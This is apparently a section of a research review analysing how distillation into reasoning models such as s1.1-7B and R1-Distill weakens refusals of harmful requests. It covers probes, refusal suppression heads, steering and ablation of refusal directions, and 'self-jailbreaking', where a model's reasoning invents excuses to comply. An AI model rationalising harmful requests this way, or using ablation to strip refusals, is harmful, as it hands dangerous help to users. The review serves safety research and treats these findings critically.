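As of December 2026, there seems to be no published feature-by-feature comparison of a distilled student with its safety-tuned starting model. s1.1-7B and its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, would be a good pair to compare. Adding the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, to the same crosscoder would help identify the refusal features that chat training introduced, because those should be present in the Instruct model and absent from the base.

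The training text would need reasoning traces and many harmful requests in the chat template, both refused and answered. BatchTopK and the ratio test would help avoid mistaking shared features for ones exclusive to one model. Yu and colleagues' method would show which features each model activates at the end of the request, at the end of the template and during the chain of thought. The comparison would also need several random seeds. The architecture with reserved features may not suit this case, since Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble with it in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a crosscoder variant for narrow fine-tuning. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) directly models the change in each MLP's computation, so every feature it finds corresponds to a change made by fine-tuning.

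If the student had lost the ability to recognize harmful requests, its harm features would no longer be active at the end of the request. If the harm features were active but the refusal features stayed inactive throughout, the student would have lost the refusal signal. If both were active and the student complied anyway, something must have overridden them. If a refusal feature never became active in the student, steering with the Instruct model's version would test whether later layers still respond to it.

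### Neurons that serve both reasoning and refusal

In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for overlap between the parts of a model involved in reasoning and those involved in refusal. They call a rise in harmful compliance that comes with stronger reasoning "reasoning-induced misalignment". It can happen without any training. Turning on chain-of-thought reasoning raised attack success in all four Qwen3 models tested, from 7.6% to 23.1% in the 32-billion-parameter model.

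Inside Qwen3-4B, harmful and harmless requests remained separable with the chain of thought on or off. When it is off, the template contains an empty thinking section, where the activations also separated requests the model would refuse from those it would answer. These two groups overlapped in an actual chain of thought. Some attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) focus on the empty section, and disabling them lowered a probe's refusal score more than disabling random heads did. Both modes use the same weights, so the difference cannot come from overwriting, which suggests redirection. However, the experiment with the heads did not measure how often the model refused.

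After fine-tuning on a reasoning task, the heads still attended to the empty section, but refused and answered requests became harder to separate there. The signal seems more likely to have weakened than to have taken a different route.

Yan and colleagues also fine-tuned eight models on GSM8K's school math problems. Attack success rose by about 5 points on average, but the effect was very uneven:

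| Model | Change after GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | +14.2 points |
| Mistral-7B | +11.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | +8.7 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | +5.8 |
| Phi3.5-MoE | +0.7 |
| OLMo2-1B | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −0.1 |
| OLMoE-7x1B | −0.4 |

Training on the same kind of problems with answers that only copied text from the question had almost no effect, so mathematical wording alone is not the cause. The team also had a language model rewrite longer solutions to take shortcuts, such as confirming a first guess without checking it. Training on these raised attack success in all eight models, by 22 points in Qwen3-4B. Training on solutions of similar length without the shortcuts lowered it in five of the eight. A student may therefore lose refusals partly because of how its teacher reasons, regardless of the subject.

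To find neurons involved in refusal, the researchers compared MLP activations on harmful requests with those on versions reworded so that the model would certainly refuse. Setting the selected neurons to zero raised attack success by an average of 13.3 points, while zeroing random neurons lowered it by 2.2. Zeroing the selected neurons also cut mathematics accuracy by 18.2 points, compared with 7.3 for random neurons. The selected neurons therefore seem to contribute to both refusal and mathematics.

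They then measured whether training turns one use into the other. For a group of neurons, δ(safe) is how much activations shrink on harmful requests after training, and δ(math) is how much they grow on math problems. The reciprocal activation shift combines the two:

RAS = 2 · δ(safe) · δ(math) / (δ(safe) + δ(math))

Across eight checkpoints of GSM8K training, RAS in the refusal neurons correlated with the rise in attack success at 0.89 in Qwen3-4B, 0.71 in both OLMo2-1B and Mistral-7B, and only 0.30 in Phi3.5-Mini. Yan and colleagues conclude that reasoning and safety compete for the same neurons, which would be a form of overwriting.

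There is good evidence that safety and reasoning share neurons, but not that they compete for them. Averaged over the four models, RAS had a correlation of 0.65 with the loss of refusals, compared with 0.54 for the growth in activity on math problems alone and 0.08 for the shrinkage on harmful requests alone. If training converted safety activity into reasoning activity, the shrinkage should have been a better predictor. The growth may correlate with the loss of refusals simply because both increase as training goes on.

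In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) concluded instead that reasoning masks an intact safety mechanism. They scored each weight in the 7B and 8B R1-Distill models by its size times the strength of its input. Then they removed the weights that ranked in the top 40% on reasoning problems but not in the top 30% on safety data. Both models gave clearly fewer harmful answers afterwards, whereas removing a random 20% of the weights made no difference.

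This favours redirection, with some reservations. The pruning deliberately spared weights that matter for safe answers, and a student too damaged to write a useful harmful answer would also count as safe. Li and colleagues note that the R1-Distill series did not start from safety-tuned models, so what the pruning uncovered in these two students is probably not an Instruct model's trained refusal. The two studies are compatible in one respect, since a model can have some neurons that serve both purposes and others that serve only reasoning.

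### Penalising movement along a safety direction

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came closer to the missing feature-by-feature comparison, though they used probes and directions instead of features. They used LoRA to train safety-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 10,000 reasoning traces from AM-DeepSeek, a distilled dataset of mathematics, code and general problems. They also tried other models and another dataset.

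| Starting model | Training data | Attack success | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | AM-DeepSeek | 10.0% → 20.3% | 4.2% → 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AM-DeepSeek | 13.3% → 25.3% | 10.4% → 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, two runs | AM-DeepSeek | 7.0% → 6.3% and 4.7% | 13.3% → 10.0% and 23.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B IT | AM-DeepSeek | 12.7% → 5.0% | 11.7% → 6.3% |
| Ministral 3 3B Instruct | AM-DeepSeek | 34.0% → 30.7% | 26.3% → 2.9% |
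| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | MetaMathQA | 10.0% → 12.7% | 4.2% → 0.4% |

*Attack success on HEx-PHI, and accuracy on a mathematics competition, as reported by Zhu and colleagues.*

Attack success rose clearly only in the two smaller Qwen models, although their reasoning scores hardly improved. Ministral's reasoning collapsed, and this loss of capability may partly explain the small fall in its harmful answers.

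In the two affected models, new probes fitted after training still distinguished harmful from harmless requests with 98% accuracy. But a probe trained to predict whether the model would refuse a given harmful request did no better after training than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a failure in deciding whether to refuse, rather than in recognizing harm.

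The first half of that description fits the evidence from other models, although accuracy near 100% leaves little room to detect a partial loss. The second half rests on a weaker test. Before training, the 3B model refused about 274 of the 300 requests, so always guessing "refuse" would have been right 91% of the time, and the probe could do little better. The 3B and 7B models still gave harmless answers to about 80% and 75% of the requests, although the introduction describes the collapse as a fall in the refusal rate to chance level. The trained models also often write a chain of thought, so whether they refuse may depend on text that comes after the position where the probe was applied.

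Results from the 14B model support this last explanation. After the same kind of training, the model almost never used the thinking format, it still refused, and the decision probe worked slightly better than before.

For the penalty, the team computed a safety direction Ŝ at each layer from 520 harmful requests, each paired once with a stock refusal and once with a compliant reply. In the middle and late layers, it points slightly away from a direction that separates correct from incorrect solutions. The penalty discourages training from moving activations along Ŝ in a chosen set M of layers:

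L = CE + γ · (1/|M|) · Σ ((h(trained) − h(original)) · Ŝ)²

Du and colleagues penalised drift along a refusal direction in a similar way, but over all layers. With γ at 0.5, penalising layers 15 to 19 in the 7B model reduced attack success from 25.3% to 11.3%, below its value before training. In the 3B model, penalising layers 20 to 26 had little effect, leaving attack success at 18.7%, because the activations still moved in later layers. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 returned attack success to its original 10.0%. Penalising more layers does not always help, though, since adding layers 20 to 23 in the 7B model raised attack success back to 19.3%.

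The penalty's success suggests that movement along Ŝ contributes to the loss of refusals, but it does not show what an ordinary student has kept, because the penalty prevents the change instead of reversing it. Across the requests whose harmfulness score changed, Zhu and colleagues also correlated movement along Ŝ with the change in score, and report 0.48 for the 3B model and 0.28 for the 7B model. They take this to mean that requests pushed further from refusal became more harmful. But Ŝ points towards refusal, so the correlation should be negative if a positive change means more harm. The result is hard to interpret because their description does not specify which score they subtracted from which.

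The penalty also worked differently in the two models. In the 3B model, it made answers that followed a chain of thought less harmful. In the 7B model, it mainly made the student use extended thinking less often, so part of the recovered safety came from not adopting the behaviour the traces were meant to teach. Before the penalty, harmful answers in both models were concentrated in responses with extended thinking. Together with the 14B result, this favours redirection over overwriting in these Qwen students, and it makes the chain of thought the natural place to look for where refusal fails.

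## Where recognition of harm turns into compliance in distilled reasoning models

Two studies followed the harm and refusal signals through the chain of thought of distilled models and reached different conclusions. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) report that the refusal signal stays strong throughout the reasoning, then collapses at the tokens that close it. Yong and Bach report that particular sentences in the reasoning make the request seem less harmful to the model.

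### A refusal score along the chain of thought

Yin and colleagues studied ten reasoning models. Five were distilled, including R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and five learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. For each model, the team fitted a linear probe on last-layer activations at the last of the fixed formatting tokens that end the chain of thought. The model computes the first token of its final answer at that token.

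The "refusal" examples were requests from AdvBench that the model had refused. The team identified refusals by stock phrases such as "I cannot" near the start of the answer. The "no refusal" examples were harmless prompts and their answers from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. The probe classified more than 95% of held-out examples correctly. Yin and colleagues call its output probability the refusal score.

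They then applied the same probe to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In models that often answered harmful requests, the probe's score rose gradually, levelled off during the reasoning, and fell abruptly at the closing tokens. This fall, which they named the refusal cliff, was largest in the deeper layers. Models that refused more reliably had little or no cliff, and in some of them the score rose at the end.

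The plateau was about as high in the unreliable models as in well-behaved models of the same family. Yin and colleagues conclude that the unreliable models intend to refuse while they reason and that something suppresses this intention just before the answer, which would be a clear case of override.

### What the plateau measures

The probe's examples are harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered, so a probe can separate the two groups by detecting harm, the coming refusal, or a mixture of both.

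At the final closing token, the probe's score does seem to follow the response, since it is low when the model goes on to comply, even though the request is just as harmful as before. But the probe was fitted only at this position. In the middle of the reasoning, the activations reflect whatever the model is writing about, and a dangerous subject may be enough to raise the score. If so, the plateau would mostly show that the model recognises harm, and part of the cliff would come from a change in what the probe measures.

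Yin and colleagues' comparisons do not rule this out. Harmless requests produce no cliff, but their scores are never high enough to fall sharply. Reliable models keep a high score to the end, but they would do so under either reading because they both recognise the harm and refuse. The similar plateau heights are also weak evidence, because the score is a probability and changes little near 1. For example, probe outputs of 5 and 10 both convert to scores above 0.99.

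A better test uses only harmful requests and compares those the model refuses with those it answers. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, did this with s1.1 and R1-Distill models. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, had the model answer from that point, and judged whether the answer was safe. They then used a linear probe to predict that judgement from the activation at the end of the last sentence before the cut. Because every request was harmful, detecting harm in the request was not enough to predict whether the answer would be safe.

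| Student | F1 from guessing | F1 of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 27.0 | 69.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22.7 | 56.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.9 | 58.0 |

*Prediction of safe answers to StrongREJECT requests, as reported by Chan and colleagues. F1 combines the share of predicted safe answers that were safe with the share of safe answers that the probe found; 100 is perfect.*

The activations therefore contain some information about the upcoming response, not just about whether the request is harmful. The signal was clearest in s1.1-7B, the only one of the three models known to have started from a safety-trained model.

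In s1.1-7B, reasoning chains that ended in a harmful answer differed from those that ended in a safe one before the closing tokens. The probe's F1 was about 50 before any reasoning and rose steadily to between 75 and 80 at the end. A probe applied to the first 20 sentences could predict with some success whether the response 50 sentences later would be safe. The probe may partly have learned which requests are easier to refuse. Still, these results fit a gradual commitment better than a cliff, in which every chain would carry an equally strong intention to refuse until the closing tokens.

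A measure based on outcomes can have the opposite shape to the plateau. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) compared chains that ended in refusal with chains that ended in compliance in four models, including Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning. The two groups were far apart at the first reasoning token, close together through most of the reasoning, and far apart again at the end. A probe at the first token predicted the final response with an AUROC of 0.84–0.95, although the token itself was almost useless for prediction. None of the four is an R1-Distill model, so the result does not transfer directly, but it casts doubt on whether a high score in mid-reasoning amounts to a decision to refuse.

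Yin and colleagues' data therefore support the claim that these distilled models still recognize harm while they reason. Showing that they also intend to refuse until the last moment would require a probe that distinguishes recognizing harm from intending to refuse.

### Attention heads that lower the refusal score

Like the chat template, the closing tokens are fixed, so Yin and colleagues looked for the attention heads that bring in the difference from earlier text. For each head, they took its output o at the last closing token, mapped it into the residual stream with the layer's output matrix W, and applied the probe to that contribution alone:

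s = w · (W o) + b

Here w and b are the probe's weights and constant. A low s means the head pushes the activation away from refusal. Most heads had little effect, but a few scattered across the deeper layers had a strongly negative one. The team calls these refusal suppression heads. The score measures only a head's direct contribution, not its effects through later layers.

Next, they ablated these heads by setting their output to zero and rescaling to keep activations at a normal size. Before the ablation, the attack success rate on JailbreakBench was 32.0% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 31.2% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. On WildJailbreak, the rates were 19.0% and 38.0%, respectively. Ablating 3% of the heads brought harmful answers below 10%. If the percentage refers to all heads, that is about 31 of the 1,024 in the Llama student. Ablating 10% more than doubled the refusal score, but the team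 did not generate answers at that level because removing so many heads can make the text incoherent.

Ablating these heads was almost guaranteed to raise the refusal score, because the team chose heads that lower it. The fall in harmful answers is stronger evidence. Even without retraining or an added refusal vector, the students became much less likely to give harmful answers, so some ability to refuse must have survived distillation, unless the ablation made the students worse at writing harmful answers.

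Heads that lower the refusal score might also carry a general signal to stop thinking and start answering, in which case removing them would disturb every response, harmful or not. Yin and colleagues do not rule this out, because they report no comparison with ablating random heads and no results for the ablated students on harmless requests or reasoning problems. They also warn that language models can partly compensate for missing components, which makes the size of any effect hard to interpret.

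### How often students excuse a harmful request

In one of Yong and Bach's examples, the student model s1.1-7B gets a request about stealing credit card data. In its reasoning, it writes that this is a serious crime, then that the user may be a security professional testing defences, though nothing in the request suggested this. Its answer gives a plan. Other reasoning chains include the assumption that the question is hypothetical or for a story, or that the user lives in a country with different laws. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking because the excuses resemble those that people use to get around a model's refusals.

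Yong and Bach had GPT-5 label the sentences in each chain and checked its labels against 250 chains they had annotated by hand. GPT-5 identified chains containing self-jailbreaking with 93.9% precision and 93.0% recall. At least one self-jailbreaking sentence occurred in 20–60% of successful attacks, depending on the model, so something else must explain the other 40–80%. They also limited the reasoning to 500 tokens, so the share in longer chains could differ.

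s1.1-7B probably did not copy the habit. Yong and Bach searched its 1,000 training examples for common phrases of this kind, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and did not find them. The R1-Distill models may have had a model to imitate. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, attribute 93.7% of the unsafe answers of DeepSeek-R1, the teacher, to self-jailbreaking, under a broader definition.

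Two further results are meant to show that the students recognize the requests as harmful. Yong and Bach asked models, including s1.1 and R1-Distill-Llama, whether each StrongREJECT request was safe or unsafe, and the models answered "unsafe" 95–99% of the time. This shows that the students can call a harmful request unsafe when asked. But every StrongREJECT request is harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would score 100%. The test would have to include harmless requests to show that the students can distinguish them from harmful ones.

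The second result is that more than 85% of self-jailbreaking chains correctly describe the request as harmful or illegal. This is partly because GPT-5's instructions define self-jailbreaking as rationalising by a model that clearly understands the request is harmful, so chains without any sign of that understanding were less likely to enter the sample. Self-jailbreaking occurs in 20–60% of successful attacks, so this result documents both an acknowledgement of harm and an excuse in roughly 17–51% of them.

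### What a rationalising sentence changes

To find out how these sentences affect the model's activations, Yong and Bach computed two directions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the true starting model of s1.1-7B. For the compliance direction, they used system prompts that told the model either to help with every request or to decline every request. For the perceived-harmfulness direction, the prompts told it to classify every request as harmful or every request as harmless. Each direction is the difference between the mean activations under the two opposing kinds of prompt, averaged over the response tokens.

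The perceived-harmfulness and compliance directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, and they have different effects. When the model was asked to classify a harmful request, subtracting the perceived-harmfulness direction made it call the request safe, while subtracting the compliance direction made it decline to classify it. Zhao and colleagues found a similar division in ordinary chat models.

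The compliance signal had already changed before any reasoning. At the last token of the prompt, the starting model's later-layer activations pointed strongly away from compliance, while those of s1.1-7B did not. Cao and colleagues found a similarly weakened signal at the end of the template after harmless fine-tuning. So the model is already more likely to comply when it starts rationalising.

The level of perceived harmfulness at the same position is not informative because it depends on which tokens are used to compute the direction. When Yong and Bach computed it from response tokens, both models appeared to represent harmful requests as safe, but when they used prompt tokens, both appeared to represent them as strongly unsafe. Only changes along the direction are worth interpreting. In the one reasoning chain where the team compared both directions, perceived harmfulness fell at rationalising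 sentences with either one.

The main experiment measured such changes in 102 cases that the team had annotated by hand. Whenever the judge flagged a sentence as self-jailbreaking, the team had the model regenerate it from the same preceding text until the judge no longer flagged it.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
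| Regenerated | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

Of the six types of excuse, assuming a good motive lowered perceived harmfulness the most, by 4.1, and speculating about legal exceptions lowered it the least, by 1.9. Each of the two signals moved in the same direction for all six types.

This comparison is well controlled because only the sentence differs. It shows that the sentence changes the activations, but the change may reflect little more than the sentence's meaning, since a direction computed from text that treats requests as harmless should respond to a sentence that does the same. Yong and Bach do not report how often the chain ended in refusal after the regenerated sentence, a number that would settle the matter.

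Ri and colleagues looked for points where their four models' reasoning switched from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance, or the reverse, and generated 100 answers from just before and just after each switch. Between 71% and 92% of the switches made no significant difference to the answers. Around three quarters happened when at least 95% of the answers were already of one kind. Of the switches that did make a difference, 87–98% moved the answers in the direction the text implied. Many rationalising sentences may therefore appear when the answer is already settled, while a minority change it.

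Other evidence from Yong and Bach suggests that the sentences can increase compliance. They added sentences written by s1.1-7B to the original harmful requests and gave these prompts to models without this reasoning training. The attack success rate rose in the Qwen starting model and in Gemma and Llama models. In that test, however, the sentences were part of the user's prompt, where a claim about a good motive is new information.

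Yong and Bach also steered s1.1-7B along the perceived-harmfulness direction, starting right after a self-jailbreaking sentence. Without steering, about 90% of the answers outlined how to carry out the request. Stronger steering produced more refusals. Since the direction came from the starting model, the student's later layers must still respond to the old harm signal by refusing, which counts against a complete loss of the link between recognition and refusal. However, Yong and Bach report no test of the same steering on harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues had found that steering along a harmfulness direction makes chat models refuse those too, so the result does not prove that the self-jailbreaking sentence had prevented the refusal.

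A student model can also rationalise a harmful request in its reasoning and still refuse it. After Yong and Bach added 50 safety examples to the training data, about 37% of the student's safe responses still contained such a rationalisation, but the student's overall tendency to comply was lower.

### Does the harm signal last until the answer?

| | Yin and colleagues | Yong and Bach |
|---|---|---|
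| Students examined internally | R1-Distill and other reasoning models | s1.1-7B |
| Measure | One probe for refused harmful against answered harmless requests | Separate directions for compliance and perceived harmfulness |
| During the reasoning | Score stays high | Perceived harmfulness falls at rationalising sentences |
| Where compliance arises | At the closing tokens | During the reasoning, in a model already more compliant |
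| Why less reasoning should help | Smaller drop at the closing tokens | No opportunity to rationalise |

Yin and colleagues argue that the student model registers harm until the end but complies anyway. Yong and Bach argue that the reasoning weakens the harm signal along the way, leaving less of it to influence the answer. These accounts conflict only if the signal stays weak, and neither study tested whether it does.

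Yin and colleagues rescaled chains of different lengths and combined them into one curve, which can hide short dips. Suppose the probe's score is 0.9 throughout each chain, except for a tenth of the chain where a rationalising sentence lowers it to 0.5, at a different point each time. The average at any point is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, so the curve looks flat. If the score stayed at 0.5 after the sentence, the average would slope down towards 0.5 well before the closing tokens. The plateau could therefore hide many brief dips, but not a lasting fall in most chains, at least if the probe responds to harm during the reasoning.

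Yong and Bach measured the change from just before a sentence to just after it. In the chain they present in detail, the reasoning returns to caution several times between excuses, so the harm signal may recover. That chain ends with a plan to give the instructions and state that they are illegal.

Such endings are common. Mao and colleagues took 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and had a language model check whether the reasoning identified the risk. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases, the reasoning identified the risk and the tested model answered anyway. They count all of these cases as self-jailbreaking and divide them by type. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B reinterpreted the user's intention as harmless in 39.2% of its cases, which is the type Yong and Bach mostly describe. It added a warning and answered in 58.5%, and became entangled in the logic of the prompt in the remaining 2.3%.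 The proportions were similar in R1 and three Qwen3 models.

A model that attaches a warning to its answer has not concluded that the request is harmless. These warnings fit Yin and colleagues' proposal that the harm signal persists to the end, while the reinterpretations fit Yong and Bach's account. The proportions also help to explain why the two estimates of self-jailbreaking differ. If reinterpretations make up about 40% of the 80% that Mao and colleagues report, they account for roughly a third of all unsafe answers, well within Yong and Bach's range of 20–60%.

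However, this evidence comes from the text of the reasoning, which does not always match the response. Chan and colleagues found that the linear probe predicted the safety of the answer better than classifiers, language models or human readers did when given the chain of thought. Harmless-looking reasoning sometimes preceded harmful answers, and the reverse also happened.

The studies also differ in what they count as compliance. Yong and Bach count any answer with a single useful detail, and by that standard R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered at least 60% of the StrongREJECT requests harmfully. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, tested the same model on the same benchmark with the safety classifier Llama Guard and found a rate of 37.4%. Yin and colleagues also used a Llama Guard model. The harmful answers they counted are probably more serious on average than Yong and Bach's,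 and the two kinds may have different causes.

### A drop at the first token of the reasoning

Yang and colleagues place the failure at the start of the chain of thought rather than the end. They compared three R1-Distill models with Instruct models from the same families. They derived refusal vectors from the attention heads that contribute most to refusal in the Instruct models, then projected the activations of both models in each pair onto these vectors at each token. The projections were fairly similar while the models processed a harmful prompt, but at the first generated token the distilled model's projection fell sharply while the Instruct model's stayed high.

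Part of this contrast is unavoidable. An Instruct model is already refusing at its first token, often with the "I" of "I'm sorry". The distilled models nearly always begin with "Okay" or "Alright", even in responses that end in refusal, so a low projection at that token may mean only that the student has started to reason. In the Llama student, the projection also fell on harmless prompts.

The size of the drop also predicts behaviour poorly. Relative to the average size of the projections, the gap between the Instruct and distilled models widened by 189% in the 8B Llama pair and by only 20% in the 7B Qwen pair, but the distilled Qwen model gave more harmful answers on StrongREJECT (49.2%, against 37.4% for the distilled Llama model). Neither distilled model was trained from the Instruct model it is compared with.

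The beginning of the reasoning affects the outcome. When Yang and colleagues forced the chain of thought to start with the word "Safety", attack success fell to 20.1% for the Qwen student and 4.5% for the Llama student. Longer phrases worked no better overall. An eight-token reminder to think about safety also made the students generally more cautious, and the Llama student's rate of wrongful refusals on XSTest rose from 5.2% to 22.4%.

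Yang and colleagues' projection, which comes from heads involved in refusing, drops before the reasoning begins, while Yin and colleagues' score, which comes from a probe that may respond to harm, stays high throughout the reasoning. Both results would follow if R1-Distill models carry a harm signal through the whole chain but have a weak refusal signal from the start. The cliff would then mark the point where the probe stops responding to the dangerous subject and starts responding to the coming answer. Applying both measures to the same chains would test this directly.

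### What happens when the reasoning is shorter

Cutting the reasoning short makes the R1 models safer. *SafeChain* (2025), the main source for this, compares several reasoning lengths. Two of its methods are ZeroThink, which forces an empty chain of thought, and LessThink, which supplies a brief stock thought so that the model can answer without much thinking. *SafeChain* reports that both reduced unsafe answers and that ZeroThink worked best. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) also describes both methods. When Yin and colleagues gradually shortened the reasoning of the two smaller R1-Distill models, the refusal cliff shrank and the models refused more often.

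Both accounts can explain this. If suppression heads act on the content of the reasoning, shorter reasoning gives them less to pass on to the closing tokens. Yong and Bach argue more simply that a model cannot rationalise without reasoning.

But in *SafeChain*, forcing the models to think for longer than usual also made them safer. Neither account predicts that, since a longer chain gives the heads more content and the model more chances to find an excuse to comply. *SafeChain* suggests that the extra reasoning lets the model reconsider its earlier steps. If so, the damage depends on what the chain contains when it stops, which its length only roughly indicates.

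Another possible explanation is the format. Distillation trained these students to write a solution after a long chain of thought, so when the chain is empty, they may revert to behavior learned before distillation. Similarly, Budathoki and colleagues' students kept most of their refusals in a format they had not been trained on. The earlier behavior includes an Instruct model's refusals in s1.1-7B, but not in the smaller R1-Distill models.

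Ending the chain of thought at different points could help distinguish between these explanations. If rationalising is the cause, stopping just before the first excuse should produce many more refusals than stopping just after it. The excuse should matter less than the amount of reasoning before the closing tokens if those tokens are the cause. Chan and colleagues generated answers from chains cut after every sentence, which is the kind of data this test needs, but they used it to train and test probes.

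Models that let users turn reasoning on or off allow a cleaner comparison, but the results are mixed. Yan and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often with reasoning on in all four Qwen3 models they tested. *SafeRBench* (2025) reports higher risk with reasoning in the smallest and largest (235 billion parameters) Qwen3 models, but lower risk in the mid-sized ones.

Ri and colleagues generated 32 answers per prompt with reasoning on and 32 with it off. Switching reasoning on changed the majority response for at most 30% of prompts. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests when reasoning was on, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse both more often. Reasoning therefore mostly shifts how readily these models comply in general. That is closer to the rise in compliance that Yong and Bach measured before the first sentence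 of reasoning than to an excuse tailored to a harmful request.

Reasoning can also make refusals harder to reverse. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that steering R1-Distill-Llama-8B reversed 39% of refusals with the chain of thought in place and 70% with it removed.

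## What steering and ablation show about refusal in distilled models

Distilled students still refuse some harmful requests, and researchers can intervene on the model to find out what produces those refusals. In ordinary chat models, ablating a single direction removes most refusals. If this also works in a student, the student has a similar internal refusal signal. It is harder to tell whether that signal came from the starting model or the teacher.

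### How much the reasoning decides

Yamaguchi and colleagues first measured how much the chain of thought determines whether a model refuses. They collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five benchmarks and added 500 more borderline ones for this test. Each of four reasoning models wrote five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain. A judge model scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance, with intermediate scores for vague or unconvincing answers.

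If a model settles the outcome before it starts to reason, answers that follow the same chain should vary as much as answers that follow different chains. They varied less:

| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation, all answers to a prompt | Standard deviation, same chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.65 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.48 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
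| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.23 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The first three models learned to reason through distillation. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning and taught it to reason about safety policies.

These averages overstate the influence of the reasoning, because small groups of answers vary less on average than large ones, even when the grouping is random. Suppose a model gives five answers after each of five reasoning chains, and one of the 25 answers complies purely by chance. The standard deviation over all 25 is √(0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 0.20. Only the chain with the compliant answer has any spread, √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.40, so the average over the five chains is 0.08, less than half the overall figure, although the reasoning had no effect.

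Individual prompts give better evidence. For one request about identity theft, all answers following the same chain received the same score, but the scores differed between the Llama student's five chains (0, 1, 0, 1 and 0). This pattern would almost never occur by chance.

### Opening sentences

To find where each model made its decision, the team restarted the model's reasoning from successive points, ten times per point, on 32 prompts of this kind per model. The outcomes converged gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, but often after the first sentence in the Llama student.

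The team then made the Llama student begin its reasoning with particular sentences and sampled 15 continuations from each. For the identity theft request, the average score ranged from 0.00 to 0.98 across five openings that all described the same request. High- and low-scoring openings differed mainly in the student's stance. Across the six requests with published results, the nine openings that say someone is asking for the material had average scores of 0.07 or lower, while the fourteen that treat the task as the student's own problem had average scores from 0.18 to 0.99.

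R1-Distill-Qwen-7B responded much like the Llama student to the same sentences. Its average score was never more than 0.40 from the Llama student's, and usually much closer. Because of this similarity, Yamaguchi and colleagues suspect that both students inherited the pattern from R1.

However, a model with another teacher might respond the same way, because an opening that describes a stranger's request naturally leads to a reply to that stranger, and one that starts working on a problem to a solution. Giving the same openings to R1 and to an unrelated reasoning model would test this. The results also cover only prompts for which the reasoning decided the outcome, so the outcome for other requests may be settled earlier.

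### Ablating the student's own refusal direction

For the ablation tests, Yamaguchi and colleagues compared a model's activations on prompts it consistently refused with its activations on prompts it consistently answered. All the prompts were harmful or borderline, so the resulting direction should reflect refusal more than harm, although the refused prompts were probably more harmful on average. The team computed one direction from the template tokens after the request and another from all chain-of-thought tokens, then ablated each at every layer and position.

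| Model | Prompts refused before | After ablating template direction | After ablating reasoning direction | Score on 24 hard prompts, template direction | Score on 24 hard prompts, reasoning direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% | 0.56 | 0.52 |

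*Results of Yamaguchi and colleagues. The percentages refer to 487 test prompts, and the 24 hard prompts are ones that all four models normally refuse.*

Ablation removed most refusals on the full test set, so the students' refusals depend on directions like those in chat models. It worked less consistently on the 24 hard prompts, and the team concludes that ablation is less reliable here than in chat models. That comparison is loose because the chat-model results come from different requests and different scoring. Unfinished answers also counted as 0, which matters most for GPT-OSS-20B because it failed to finish 40% of its chains after the team ablated the template direction.

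In the Llama student, the reasoning direction worked far better than the template direction on the hard prompts. This student's refusals therefore seem to depend heavily on what happens after the template end, by which point a chat model's refusal would already be determined. In the Qwen student, the template direction worked slightly better. The two directions generally had a low cosine similarity, so refusal during the reasoning is not simply a continuation of the signal at the template end.

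Ablating the reasoning direction also made the models worse at reasoning. Scores fell in ten of twelve tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning, typically by 5–30% of their original value. Arditi and colleagues had found little such damage in chat models. Refusal and reasoning may share a direction in these models, but the direction may also capture more than refusal. It is an average over whole chains of thought, and chains that work through a task differ in many ways from chains that discuss whether to help, some of which may matter for solving problems.

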